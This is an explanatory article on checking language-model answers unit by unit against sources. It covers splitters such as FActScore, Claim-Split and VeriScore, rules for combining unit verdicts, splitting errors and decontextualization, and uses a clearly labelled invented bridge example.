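# Splitting a Model's Answer into Information Units Before Checking It Against Sources

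## What does it mean to check an answer unit by unit?

Unit-level checking is a way to test text from a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, against the documents that should support it. A person or a program first rewrites the text as a list of short statements, each with one piece of its content, and then compares each statement with the documents separately. Researchers call these statements atomic facts, atomic claims, sub-claims or propositions. *Post-Hoc Answer Attribution for Grounded and Trustworthy Long Document Comprehension* (Sancheti, Goswami and Srinivasan, 2024) uses the term information units. The rewriting step is called splitting or decomposition. Direct checking skips this step and compares a whole answer or sentence with the documents at once.

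The method exists because language models write fluent sentences that mix accurate and invented content. In *FACTSCORE*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT for short biographies and found that the average sentence contained about 4.4 facts. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some facts but not others. Statements also need to be compared with documents when a model summarizes an article, answers from search results, or answers from memory and someone then looks for evidence.

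### One sentence, checked two ways

Suppose a user asks about a bridge and a model answers with one sentence: "Ada Lindqvist designed the Varrick Bridge, which opened in 1931 and is 420 metres long." The bridge is invented, and so is the source that the model had in front of it:

1. The Varrick Bridge opened to traffic in May 1931.
2. It replaced a ferry that had run since 1874.
3. The bridge is 420 metres long and carries two lanes of road.
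4. A storm closed it for six weeks in 1962.

A careful direct check returns "unsupported", since the source doesn't name a designer. The reader learns that something in the sentence lacks backing but has to recheck the whole sentence to find out what. A scale with a middle label would return "partially supported", which is more informative but still doesn't identify the unsupported part. A less careful check might pass the sentence outright. *CREDENCE* (2026), a system for splitting claims before fact-checking, offers an explanation: strong evidence for two parts of a three-part claim can outweigh evidence against the third.

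The unit-by-unit check produces a small table instead.

| Information unit | Supporting source sentence | Support verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Varrick Bridge opened in 1931. | 1 | supported |
| The Varrick Bridge is 420 metres long. | 3 | supported |
| Ada Lindqvist designed the Varrick Bridge. | none | unsupported |

Now the reader knows which statement to look up elsewhere, and where to confirm the other two.

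Real cases can be less obvious. *MiniCheck* (2024), which trains small models to check sentences against documents, works through a sentence summarising a broadcast interview, which says that some airlines regard weather and labour problems as beyond their control and that experts disagree. The sentence contains four facts, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labour. In the interview, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labour, so the source doesn't support the fact that experts disagree about weather. A verifier (the model that decides whether a source supports a statement) has to test all four facts even if nobody writes them down. Splitting the sentence makes those tests explicit, but experiments are needed to tell whether it also makes them more accurate.

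### Attribution, faithfulness and truth

The standard for "supported" owes much to *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021), which uses "attribution" to mean the accurate use of source documents to support generated text. A statement s is attributable to a set of passages P if a typical hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s". Annotators first judged whether they could understand the output without seeing the source. If they could, they then judged whether the source fully supported *all* of the information in the output.

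The emphasis on "all" makes this a strict test. An output fails if any span of it lacks support, if its wording is misleading, or if it changes even a slight detail. The bridge sentence is therefore not attributable to its source, although two thirds of it is. The test does allow some inference. If a source dates George Harrison's birth to February 1943 and the release of his first solo album to November 1968, a hearer can accept that, according to the source, he was 25 when the album came out, though the source never states his age.

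This check measures faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied sources, whatever their quality. It doesn't establish whether a statement is true. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factuality aside and treat source quality as a separate measurement. Lindqvist may well have designed the bridge, in which case the third unit is true but unfaithful. The first unit is faithful, but it would be false if the source had the opening year wrong.

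Both mismatches occur in real data. Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *WICE*, compared Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite, and believe that many of the sentences those pages don't support are still true. As an example of the other mismatch, Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article whose text credited a film with various awards while a table in the same article listed only one. They therefore define support relative to a chosen source that readers trust, and make no claim about truth in general.

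### Finding passages and giving verdicts

Under the definition of attribution, the system has to supply the passages P, and someone has to decide whether P supports the statement. Splitting the answer can help or hurt either task, so a result about one task does not carry over to the other.

The first task is to find the source passages that support an answer. Sancheti and colleagues study post-hoc attribution, in which this search begins only after the answer exists. Their system receives a question, a document with numbered sentences and a finished answer. For each answer sentence, it has to return the numbers of the document sentences that support it. In one of their examples, about the release date of a video game, the first answer sentence needs two document sentences, one for the date and one for the event at which the publisher announced it.

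The second job is giving the support verdict: supported, unsupported or, in some studies, partially supported. The verifier may receive the relevant passages and need not point to any of them. Kamoi and colleagues set the two jobs as separate tasks on the same data. *MiniCheck* also distinguishes them in a footnote, noting that splitting may be necessary for retrieving evidence even when it is unnecessary for judging it.

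The bridge sentence shows that a system can do one job perfectly without doing the other. A system that cites sentences 1 and 3 has found every supporting passage and would get full marks. But the citations don't show that the designer's name is unsupported, and a reader who sees two correct citations after the sentence may trust all of it. A verifier that answers "unsupported" is also correct, but its answer doesn't help anyone find the opening date in the source.

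Neither job covers what the answer leaves out. The bridge sentence omits the ferry and the storm, so no unit corresponds to them and a unit-by-unit check will never reach them. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, separates factual precision (the reference backs every claim in the answer) from completeness (the answer covers what the reference contains). Splitting the answer addresses only factual precision.

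### What counts as "undecomposed"

The unsplit baseline varies a good deal between studies. It can be a whole answer, as in Zhang's experiments, where a model judges it in a single call. Balasubramaniam, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposition-Enhanced Training for Post-Hoc Attributions in Language Models*, also start from the whole answer when they look for citations, but some of their answers are only a few words long. For example, the answer to whether two film directors had the same nationality is "Yes, both were American", which splits into one unit per director.

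More often the baseline is a single sentence or claim. Sancheti and colleagues and *MiniCheck* use one sentence of a longer text, and Kamoi and colleagues use one Wikipedia sentence, which yields three units on average. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) uses 399 complex claims from rumours posted on Twitter during breaking news, which split into 1,169 units, or about three each. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) uses four test sets labelled by sentence and two labelled by whole response.

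In Min and colleagues' data, a biography of 110 to 150 words contains roughly 26 to 41 facts. A verifier's success on a three-fact sentence is little evidence of how well it would check the whole biography at once. Splitting might therefore help with long answers even if a study finds that it adds nothing for single sentences.

### How studies score the two jobs

For finding passages, the usual measures are precision, recall and F1. Precision is the share of returned passages that are right, and recall is the share of right passages that the system returned. Take a system that cites sentences 1, 3 and 4 for the bridge sentence. Two of its three citations are right, so precision is 0.67, and it has missed nothing, so recall is 1. A more cautious system that cites only sentence 1 has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

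F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The first system scores 0.80 and the second 0.67. Balasubramaniam and colleagues use an equivalent formula for this score, which is twice the overlap between the returned and correct citations, divided by the sum of the two sets' sizes.

Some studies cap the number of citations. Sancheti and colleagues report all three measures at caps of one, two and four citations per answer sentence. The bridge sentence needs two passages, so no system can get a recall above 0.5 on it at a cap of one. Scores at different caps are therefore not comparable.

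Verdicts need another measure because supported and unsupported cases rarely come in equal numbers. A verifier that calls everything supported is right on two of the three bridge units, an accuracy of 67%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported cases (here 100%) and on unsupported cases (here 0%), which gives 50%, the same as random guessing. *MiniCheck* uses this measure throughout. Akhter and colleagues report it next to macro-F1, which computes F1 for each label separately and then averages the results. The same verifier gets 0.80 on "supported" and 0 on "unsupported", so its macro-F1 is 0.40. In their data, about 70% of the claims are true once those that nobody could verify are set aside, so a model that always answered "true" would have a plain accuracy of about 70% on them.

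### From unit verdicts to one verdict

Checking a sentence unit by unit produces several verdicts, but a reader may want a single verdict or a benchmark may require one. The rule for combining the verdicts is therefore part of the method, and changing it can reverse the overall result even if the units, source and verifier stay the same.

The strictest rule is that every unit must pass. *MiniCheck* applies it in its experiments with splitting, and it matches the "all of the information" standard of Rashkin and colleagues. *DeepFact* (2026) uses a three-label version to turn the unit verdicts of older fact-checkers into sentence verdicts. A sentence is contradictory if any unit is contradicted, inconclusive if no unit is contradicted but at least one is inconclusive, and supported otherwise. *CREDENCE* gives the same rule in one place and a majority vote in another. These can lead to opposite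 verdicts, since the bridge sentence would pass under a majority vote but not under the stricter rule.

Many verifiers return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. *FIZZ* (2024), a method for detecting errors in summaries, uses the lowest unit score as the score of the whole summary. Applying a threshold to this score gives the same verdict as requiring every unit to meet that threshold, but the score also shows how weak the weakest unit was. Kamoi and colleagues tried the lowest score and found it quite sensitive to mistakes in splitting or verification. They settled on the harmonic mean (the number of units divided by the sum of the reciprocals of their scores) as a compromise between the minimum and an ordinary average.

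Suppose a verifier gives the two good bridge units a score of 0.9 each and the designer unit 0.3. The harmonic mean of the three scores is 3 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.3) = 0.54.

| Aggregation rule | Result for 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit must pass | third unit fails | unsupported |
| Lowest score | 0.30 | unsupported |
| Harmonic mean | 0.54 | supported |
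| Geometric mean | 0.62 | supported |
| Ordinary average | 0.70 | supported |
| Share of units supported | 0.67 | usually left as a score |

At *MiniCheck*'s default threshold of 0.5, the lowest score and the harmonic mean give opposite verdicts on the same sentence. The lowest score is right here, because the source does not name a designer. If the source had named her in a roundabout phrase that the verifier misread, the 0.3 would have been a mistake, and the harmonic mean would have given the right verdict despite it.

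The length of a text also affects its overall score. If three units score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their harmonic mean is 0.54. Adding seven more units at 0.9 raises the mean to 0.75, while the lowest score stays at 0.3. A rule that requires every unit to pass has the opposite problem, because it rejects more fully supported texts as they get longer. If a verifier correctly passes each supported unit 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, a fully supported sentence of three units passes 86% of the time, but a fully supported biography of thirty units passes only 21% of the time.

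The geometric mean in the table comes from *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026). It is the nth root of the product of the n unit scores, so a low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. The method also flags the entire response if any unit scores zero or below, which can happen when the evidence against the unit matches or outweighs the evidence for it.

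The share of supported units instead measures how much of the text the sources support. Min and colleagues introduced their score in response to all-or-nothing rules, which give zero both to a text with two thirds of its facts supported and to one with only a tenth supported. Several current metrics for summaries also use the share of supported units, as *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes. However, this method weights every unit equally, so an invented designer lowers the bridge sentence's score as much as a wrong length would. A model can also raise its share by writing fewer and safer facts.

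A language model can replace the fixed rule. Akhter and colleagues give the model the original claim, its units, the evidence and, in some settings, the unit labels, and it then labels the claim as a whole. It can discount a unit that hardly matters, which no formula in the table can do, but it can also mislabel a claim whose unit labels are all correct.

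## How is an answer split, and what goes wrong in the splitting?

Every rule for combining verdicts needs a list of units, which a splitter has to write from the answer. The splitter is usually a language model given a short instruction and a few worked examples, and it makes mistakes. In most systems the verifier receives only the units, so it can't detect that one is garbled or that another is missing.

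### From content units to prompted models

People who evaluate summaries were splitting text by hand long before language models did it. In the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau published in 2004, annotators read several human-written summaries of the same material and mark the pieces of content that recur, even if the wording differs. Nenkova and Passonneau called these pieces summarization content units. A new summary gets credit for each unit it expresses, and units that more of the human-written summaries share count for more. Min and colleagues liken their atomic facts to these units but weight every fact equally.

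Marking units by hand is slow, and some automatic substitutes relied on grammar. A parser works out which words in a sentence depend on which, and a second program extracts each verb or description together with the things it applies to. But grammar is an imperfect guide to meaning. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tested one such system, PredPatt, on generated biographies. It turned a mention of civil rights into the unit "Rights are civil", and a sentence about the mathematician John Nash's two degrees into "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of PredPatt's units followed from the sentence they came from, even though a language model had rewritten its fragments as full sentences. When the researchers simply prompted a language model to split the plain sentence, at least 96% of the units followed from it.

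Prompting also needs no annotated training data, which is one reason Kamoi and colleagues preferred it to earlier automatic methods. Nearly all the experiments in the later sections use prompted splitters, and three of those splitters recur.

### FActScore, Claim-Split and VeriScore

FActScore, the biography checker of Min and colleagues, is designed to split an answer into as many small facts as possible. A program cuts the answer into sentences and passes each one to a language model with the instruction "Please breakdown the following sentence into independent facts". In the configuration Wanner and colleagues describe, eight worked examples come before the sentence. Seven are fixed, and a retrieval program picks the eighth for its similarity to the sentence. When Min and colleagues had people check the facts, annotators first corrected the model's list, but the automatic version uses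 the list uncorrected.

FActScore splits everything in a sentence into units, whether or not it can be checked, and doesn't replace pronouns with names. One unit it extracted from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty is "His notable film credits include The Game", which doesn't identify him.

Claim-Split is the splitter that Kamoi and colleagues wrote to build WiCE, their dataset of Wikipedia sentences and cited web pages. Its instruction, "Segment the following sentence into individual facts", is nearly the same as FActScore's, but its six worked examples differ in that they cover everything in the original sentence without splitting it as finely as possible. Kamoi and colleagues also instructed the people who checked the results to ignore cases where a unit could be split further.

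Those checkers, crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, reviewed the units for 700 sentences. The units covered all the information in 92.3% of the sentences, and 97.7% of the units were correct. About a third of the errors were minor, such as a dropped parenthesis, and better examples in the prompt might prevent them. Others have no easy fix. In one sentence, Howard lives in Camden with his wife Cerys, a doctor. Claim-Split produced a unit for Cerys being a doctor but none for Howard living with her, because the same few words contained both facts. In another sentence, Elisabeth Murdoch set up Shine Limited after leaving her previous job. Claim-Split produced one unit about the founding and one about the departure. Both would still be true if she had founded the company first, so checking them doesn't verify the order of events.

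Kamoi and colleagues corrected such errors by hand in the development and test portions of WiCE. Experiments that use these corrected units therefore start with fewer errors than a splitter would produce in practice.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) extract only claims that can be checked. They object that earlier splitters treat every sentence as a source of facts, although answers also contain advice, opinions, examples and stories. They mainly compare their method with SAFE, a fact-checker by Wei and colleagues (2024) that builds on FActScore's prompt. SAFE extracted "3.2 is a number" from one text and "My grandpa assembled a TV" from another.

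A VeriScore unit describes one event or state, including the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. "Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California, U.S." is therefore one unit, and the verifier must find support for the founder, the year and the place before passing it. Larger units also preserve statements that would lose their meaning if split. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the statement that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

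The splitter works through the answer with a sliding window. At each step it receives one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after it, and the user's question if there was one. It extracts units only from the marked sentence and uses the rest to replace pronouns with names. The number of units per sentence varies widely with the kind of text. GPT-4's answers yielded 2.08 for biographies and 0.03 for short stories.

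Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. The comparison somewhat favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to choose the list with the most checkable and the least uncheckable content, which is VeriScore's stated aim. Song and colleagues also left out SAFE's relevance filter to save time and money, though they report that the filter removes checkable claims too.

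VeriScore also changes the scoring, using an F1 score in which precision is the share of units that are supported. Recall is the number of supported units divided by K, capped at 1, where K is the median number of units in the tested models' answers to that kind of question. If K is 20, an answer with ten units, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.67, so a model can no longer get full marks by writing a few safe facts. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure and runs it with GPT-5.

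*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) ran all three splitters with the same language model, GPT-4o-mini, which makes the splitters' outputs easy to compare.

| Text to split | Average length in tokens | FActScore units | Claim-Split units | VeriScore units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences (WiCE) | 34 | 3.9 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Political claims (ClaimDecomp) | 36 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
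| ChatGPT answers (FELM) | 67 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Bing Chat answers (BingChat) | 352 | 57.6 | 18.3 | 23.2 |

The splitters differ by one or two units on single sentences, but FActScore produces about three times as many units as Claim-Split on the long Bing Chat answers.

### The same passage in two versions

One of the ChatGPT answers is about the Sukhoi Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. It mentions development challenges, including delays and budget constraints, and concerns about the aircraft's "engine and stealth capabilities". It ends by saying that the aircraft's success will depend on various factors, and names two. Hu and colleagues show how FActScore and VeriScore split this text (the aircraft's name is shortened here).

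| FActScore | VeriScore |
|---|---|
| The Su-57 has faced challenges in its development. | The Su-57 has faced challenges in its development. |
| The challenges faced by the Su-57 include delays. | The Su-57 has experienced delays in its development. |
| The challenges faced by the Su-57 include budget constraints. | The Su-57 has faced budget constraints in its development. |
| There are concerns about the aircraft's engine. | There are concerns about the engine capabilities of the Su-57. |
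| There are concerns about the aircraft's stealth capabilities. | There are concerns about the stealth capabilities of the Su-57. |
| The success of the Su-57 will depend on a variety of factors. | (none) |
| One factor is its performance in combat situations. | (none) |
| Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military. | (none) |

FActScore's last two units are useless on their own, since a verifier can't tell what the factors affect or which aircraft is meant. VeriScore names the Su-57 in every unit but extracts nothing from the final sentence. Hu and colleagues count that as an omission, but it is defensible by VeriScore's own standard, because it's hard to imagine a source that would refute the claim that an aircraft's success depends on a variety of factors. The splitters differ more subtly in the fourth row, where the original phrase can mean concerns about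 the engine or about the engine's capabilities, and each splitter uses one reading without flagging the other.

### Four kinds of splitting error

Hu and colleagues examined cases where a direct check gave the right verdict but a unit-by-unit check gave the wrong one. They sorted the splitting errors they found into four groups.

| Error | Original text | What went wrong in the units |
|---|---|---|
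| Omitted context | France cancelled visas and deported Pakistani citizens because Imran Khan had criticised President Macron's comments on Islam. | They report the cancellations and deportations but not the reason. |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | One reads "The bacterium was discovered in 1882", without naming the bacterium. |
| Over-splitting | The full Su-57 answer, which opens with a disclaimer | The list begins with "I am an AI language model". |
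| Altered meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. | They state that the two men did *not* found these institutions. |

Altered meaning can do the most damage, because a verifier can judge every unit correctly and still pass a false claim. This would happen with the claim about Marcos and Rizal, which is false even though its units are true. An omission can have the same effect if the omitted part was false. Ambiguity more often leads the verifier to reject a true claim, because it finds nothing that clearly matches the unit.

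To count the errors, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o label the output of FActScore and VeriScore. People who checked 100 of its labels agreed with 83. FActScore over-split far more often than VeriScore, which more often left out context. FActScore also produced more ambiguous units from single claims than from whole answers, probably because a claim that is already concise has little left to divide. The count doesn't include Claim-Split, but Kamoi and colleagues classified 30 of its errors themselves. Dropped clauses were the most common problem, and over-splitting accounted for four of the 30.

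People differ on what counts as over-splitting. In explaining the Su-57 example, Hu and colleagues object to listing delays and budget constraints as separate units. But VeriScore's list also separates them, and a source could easily confirm one without the other. Under the definition used here, over-splitting means cutting an answer beyond its separately checkable content, so separating delays from budget constraints is fine, but the unit about being a language model is over-splitting.

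### Having a model review the units

If these errors cause wrong verdicts, correcting them should make the verdicts more accurate. To test this, Hu and colleagues gave a language model the original text, the units and definitions of the four errors. The model had to reason about the list of units, name any errors, judge the list as a whole and write a better one if necessary. GPT-4o-mini then checked the old and new units against search results. The table shows the balanced accuracy of the final verdicts.

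| Test set | Splitter | Original units | Reviewed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimDecomp | VeriScore | 59.37 | 59.91 |
| ClaimDecomp | FActScore | 58.06 | 58.56 |
| FELM | VeriScore | 67.28 | 68.30 |
| FELM | FActScore | 57.86 | 66.95 |
| BingChat | VeriScore | 54.20 | 55.20 |
| BingChat | FActScore | 49.93 | 56.72 |

All six scores rose, but four of the gains were about a point or less. FELM has 184 answers in this test, so a one-point gain there is about two answers. The two large gains were for FActScore on whole answers, where it had produced the longest lists.

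Better splitting may not explain these gains. The reviewing model could also classify a text as needing no splitting and return it whole, so part of the gain may come from undoing the split. On FELM, the reviewed FActScore units score less than two points above the 65.28 that the same verifier reached with no splitting. Hu and colleagues also don't name the reviewing model. If it was GPT-4o, which had labelled the errors, a stronger model was correcting GPT-4o-mini's work. The experiment does show that FActScore's original units caused much of its poor result on FELM, since the answers and the verifier stayed the same.

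### How the splitter's errors count against the answering model

FActScore is meant to measure the model that wrote the answer, but it is the share of units that are supported, and the splitter determines the units. The score can therefore change while the answer stays the same. The bridge sentence from the previous section has two supported units and an unsupported one about the designer, so it scores 67%. If the splitter drops the unit about the designer, the score rises to 100%. If it keeps all three and invents an unsupported fourth, such as that the Varrick Bridge is a suspension bridge, the score falls to 50% and the answering model is penalized for a claim it never made. If it instead adds two trivial supported units, that the bridge has a length and that it has opened, the score rises to 80%.

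Repetition distorts the score in a similar way. Song and colleagues found that SAFE split one statement about Longwood House into four units: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If the house were not a museum, the answering model's single error would be counted as three false units.

Wanner and colleagues measured this effect on real answers. They ran FActScore with different splitters on the same biographies, which Min and colleagues had collected from 12 language models, 500 from each. They used GPT-3.5 for every splitter that needed a language model.

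| Splitter | Units per biography | Units that follow from the original sentence | Average FActScore result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples based on Russell's logic | 43.5 | 96.0% | 33.0% |
| Prompt that asks for as much splitting as possible | 32.9 | 97.2% | 34.9% |
| FActScore's own prompt | 32.6 | 97.2% | 35.3% |
| Prompt that includes a grammatical parse | 28.1 | 93.9% | 33.8% |
| Claim-Split's prompt | 20.2 | 98.1% | 33.0% |
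| PredPatt (parser) | 33.2 | 86.0% | 24.1% |

The prompted splitters give results within 2.3 points of each other, and the two that differ most in the number of units have the same average. PredPatt's garbled units lower the result by about ten points. They also change the ranking of the answering models. GPT-4 ranks first with every prompted splitter, but with PredPatt it ranks below ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B, a much weaker open model.

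As a remedy, Wanner and colleagues recommend checking each unit against its original sentence and discarding any that the sentence doesn't support. This raised the average from 35.3% to 38.0% for FActScore's own prompt and from 24.1% to 27.6% for PredPatt, but most of PredPatt's deficit remained. The filter removes invented content, but it can't restore what the splitter left out, and it keeps an odd unit such as "Rights are civil" if the filtering model classifies it as implied by the sentence.

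The same check also gives DecompScore, which measures a splitter by the average number of units per biography that follow from the original sentences. The researchers' own splitter scored highest, at 42.3. They had rewritten FActScore's 21 worked examples by hand, following Bertrand Russell's idea that an atomic fact gives a property of one thing or a relation between things. The worked examples seem to matter more than the instruction, since two prompts with different instructions and the same examples produced almost the same number of units.

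DecompScore rewards long lists, even when their length comes from repetition. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024), in *DNDSCORE*, later filtered the Russell-based splitter's units with CORE, which keeps only distinct and informative units. CORE removed nearly half of them, cutting the average from 43.5 to 24.0 per biography, but the FActScore result changed by less than a point.

### Units that make no sense alone

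*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) defines an atomic claim as an indivisible minimal fact and requires that a reader be able to judge it without the surrounding text. These two requirements conflict because the smaller a unit is, the more its meaning depends on the rest of the answer.

The usual repair is decontextualization, rewriting a unit so that a reader can understand it alone. The simplest form replaces a pronoun with a name. Other forms complete a partial name or add a phrase that identifies the person or event. Each addition makes the unit easier to interpret and gives the verifier more to check.

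The DnDScore paper illustrates the problem with an invented biography of Quentin Tarantino. The biography contains the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema", though Tarantino was born in 1963. Splitting the sentence yields "He was a director", which is true of Tarantino but can't be checked without knowing who "he" is. Decontextualization turns this unit into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which identifies the person but is false, because the rewriting restored the error that splitting had separated out. The other two units from the sentence pick up the same decade, so the error appears in all three.

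Rewriting sentences before splitting them creates a different problem. If a model adds to every sentence that Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker, the splitter will extract that fact from each one, and every copy raises the share of supported units.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, conclude that fully atomic facts are the wrong unit. They propose "molecular" facts, which can stand alone and contain as little added information as possible. Their method first prompts a model to look for ambiguities in the unit, such as a name that several people share, and then prompts it to rewrite the unit to resolve them.

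DnDScore uses one call to a language model to produce each unit in two forms, bare and decontextualized (rewritten to make sense on its own). The verifier receives both forms and the source document, but has to judge only the bare unit, using the longer form to understand it. This helps when the added context is wrong. In a biography of the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, one bare unit was that he began his wrestling career, and the decontextualized form added a real name that belongs to a different wrestler. FActScore's verifier accepted the bare unit and rejected the decontextualized one. DnDScore accepted the unit despite the wrong name.

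On the same 6,000 biographies, Wanner and colleagues compared FActScore's verdicts on units before and after decontextualization. Decontextualization changed about 16% of the units from unsupported to supported and about 3% from supported to unsupported. Pronouns accounted for nearly half of the changes to supported. For example, "She has appeared in several television series" was judged unsupported until "She" was replaced with "Susan Sarandon". In contrast, "The sitcom featured Matthew Perry as a lead actor" was judged supported until the rewriting named the sitcom as *The Matt Payne Show*, in which Perry was not the lead.

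Bare units from the Russell-based splitter gave an average overall score of 33.0%, and decontextualizing them raised it to 46.0%. The highest average, 61.5%, came from decontextualizing the sentence first, then splitting it, and giving the verifier the rewritten sentence as context. These differences are much larger than the 2.3 points between the prompted splitters.

A higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, though. The researchers compare the scores with each other and discuss examples, but they don't test the verdicts against human judgements. In one of their examples of helpful context, the verifier accepted a unit about Prince Daniel of Sweden only after the rewriting had described him as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip. He is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier accepted a sentence with a false detail.

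### Claimify's tests for extracted claims

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) evaluates a splitter by three properties of its units. The first is entailment, which means that if the original text is true, the units must be true too. The Marcos and Rizal units would fail this test.

The second is coverage, which they measure piece by piece. Their example, "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", contains one opinion and two checkable numbers. A splitter that returns the two numbers and leaves out "iconic" gets everything right. One that returns "The American flag is iconic" and "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" makes three mistakes, because it includes the opinion and misses both numbers. A cruder test that checks only whether the splitter identified the sentence as containing facts would rate the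 two equally. The finer test has its own circularity, because someone must first break the sentence into pieces to know what the units should cover.

The third property is decontextualization, which they judge by whether missing context changes the result of the check, not by whether the wording looks complete. Suppose John Smith argues for government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and the splitter writes "John Smith supports government regulations". The unit reads well on its own, but a search may find him opposing regulation in healthcare, and the verifier will then reject a unit that came from a true sentence. By contrast, a unit in which "the court" halted the Florida recount and helped secure Bush's presidency looks incomplete but can still be checked, because only one court fits the description.

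The test therefore works in three steps:

1. A model writes a second version of the unit with as much context as possible.
2. The system searches for evidence for each version separately.
3. The verifier judges each version against its own evidence. If it supports the original unit, it also checks whether that evidence supports the longer version.

If the two verdicts differ, the missing context mattered and the unit fails. There can still be a problem when the verdicts match. Suppose a sentence calls a political adviser named Miller the architect of an immigration policy, and the splitter extracts "Miller has been described as an architect". A search could then find a Miller who designs buildings, and the verifier would support the unit for the wrong reason. The third step catches this, because a page about a building designer doesn't support the longer version. The shorter unit can also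 do better in the test, when its search finds evidence for both versions and the longer one's search finds none. A unit's result depends on its wording, the search engine and the verifier, so the same unit may pass in one system and fail in another.

Metropolitansky and Larson deliberately leave out atomicity because splitting has no natural end. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides sensibly into one unit per state. But one could also extract "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists", and a measure that rewards atomicity would keep rewarding such splits. They add that in earlier experiments, more atomic units did not consistently improve fact-checking.

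Metropolitansky and Larson's splitter, Claimify, removes uncheckable content from each sentence and then looks for ambiguity before splitting it. Suppose an answer credits AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable farming "at Company A and Company B". It may mean that both companies saw progress in both fields, or that each saw it in one. If the context shows which is meant, Claimify rewrites the sentence to say so. If readers would probably disagree, it discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It discarded 2.4% to 5.4% of sentences for this reason, depending on the language model. Discarding avoids wrong guesses but leaves those sentences unchecked, so a system that uses Claimify should tell the reader which ones they are. Claimify also puts context it has inferred in square brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]",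 so that a reader can see what it added. Metropolitansky and Larson found that it outperformed existing methods, but they judged it by the criteria they had designed it to meet.

### Comparing splitters with human-written units

A more direct test is to compare a splitter's units with units that people wrote for the same sentences. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for answers to questions about videos. It tested three Gemini models on 635 examples, each with a sentence and a human-written list of facts. In the full procedure, the model first rewrites the sentence, using the preceding text to resolve pronouns, and then splits it in a separate step. The paper compared this with skipping the rewriting and with rewriting and splitting in a single step. It also compared splitting the answer one sentence at a time with splitting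 it all at once.

| Procedure (Gemini 3 Pro) | F1, one sentence at a time | F1, whole answer at once |
|---|---|---|
| Decontextualize, then split | 81.8 | 80.1 |
| Split without decontextualizing | 79.8 | 79.0 |
| Both in a single pass | 78.8 | 79.7 |

Decontextualizing first and then splitting sentence by sentence scored best. The three procedures ranked in the same order for all three models when they worked by sentence. The order was less consistent with whole answers, and the single pass scored slightly higher than the other procedures for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rewriting here was lighter than in the DnDScore experiments. Replacing pronouns with names adds few new facts for the splitter to extract repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that heavier rewriting would help.

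The F1 score in this test measures shared words. For each unit from the model, the researchers find the human-written unit with the greatest word overlap, and they average these overlaps to get precision. They do the same in the other direction for recall. This measure barely penalizes small errors with large consequences. If the human unit is "The Varrick Bridge opened in 1931" and the splitter writes 1913, five of the six words match and the unit scores 0.83, which is above the best average in the table. Decontextualizing may also score higher partly because a unit with a name in it shares more words with a human-written unit that uses the name. The differences of two or three points are therefore modest evidence that the procedure produces more faithful units, and they don't establish that a verifier would reach better verdicts with those units.

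## Why might small units match evidence more reliably?

Even a splitter that makes no mistakes is worth using only if its units are easier to match with evidence than the original sentence. There are four reasons to expect the units to be easier to match, but each depends on an assumption that doesn't always hold. Experiments on short sentences also cast doubt on the simpler idea that a smaller statement is easier to judge.

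### An answer sentence can combine several source sentences

The sentence about the bridge combines the bridge's opening year from one source sentence with its length from another. Neither source sentence supports the whole answer, so a system that compares the answer with one source sentence at a time finds no good match. After splitting, the year and the length are in separate units, each fully supported by one source sentence.

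Some sentences in real answers also draw on more than one source sentence. In a dataset of answers from search tools such as Bing Chat, Sancheti and colleagues count an average of 1.45 to 1.60 supporting sentences per answer sentence. With an average this low, many answer sentences have only one supporting sentence, and splitting can't help those in this way. Wikipedia sentences draw on more source sentences. In Kamoi and colleagues' data, a supported sentence has an average of 3.4 supporting sentences, compared with 1.9 for a supported unit.

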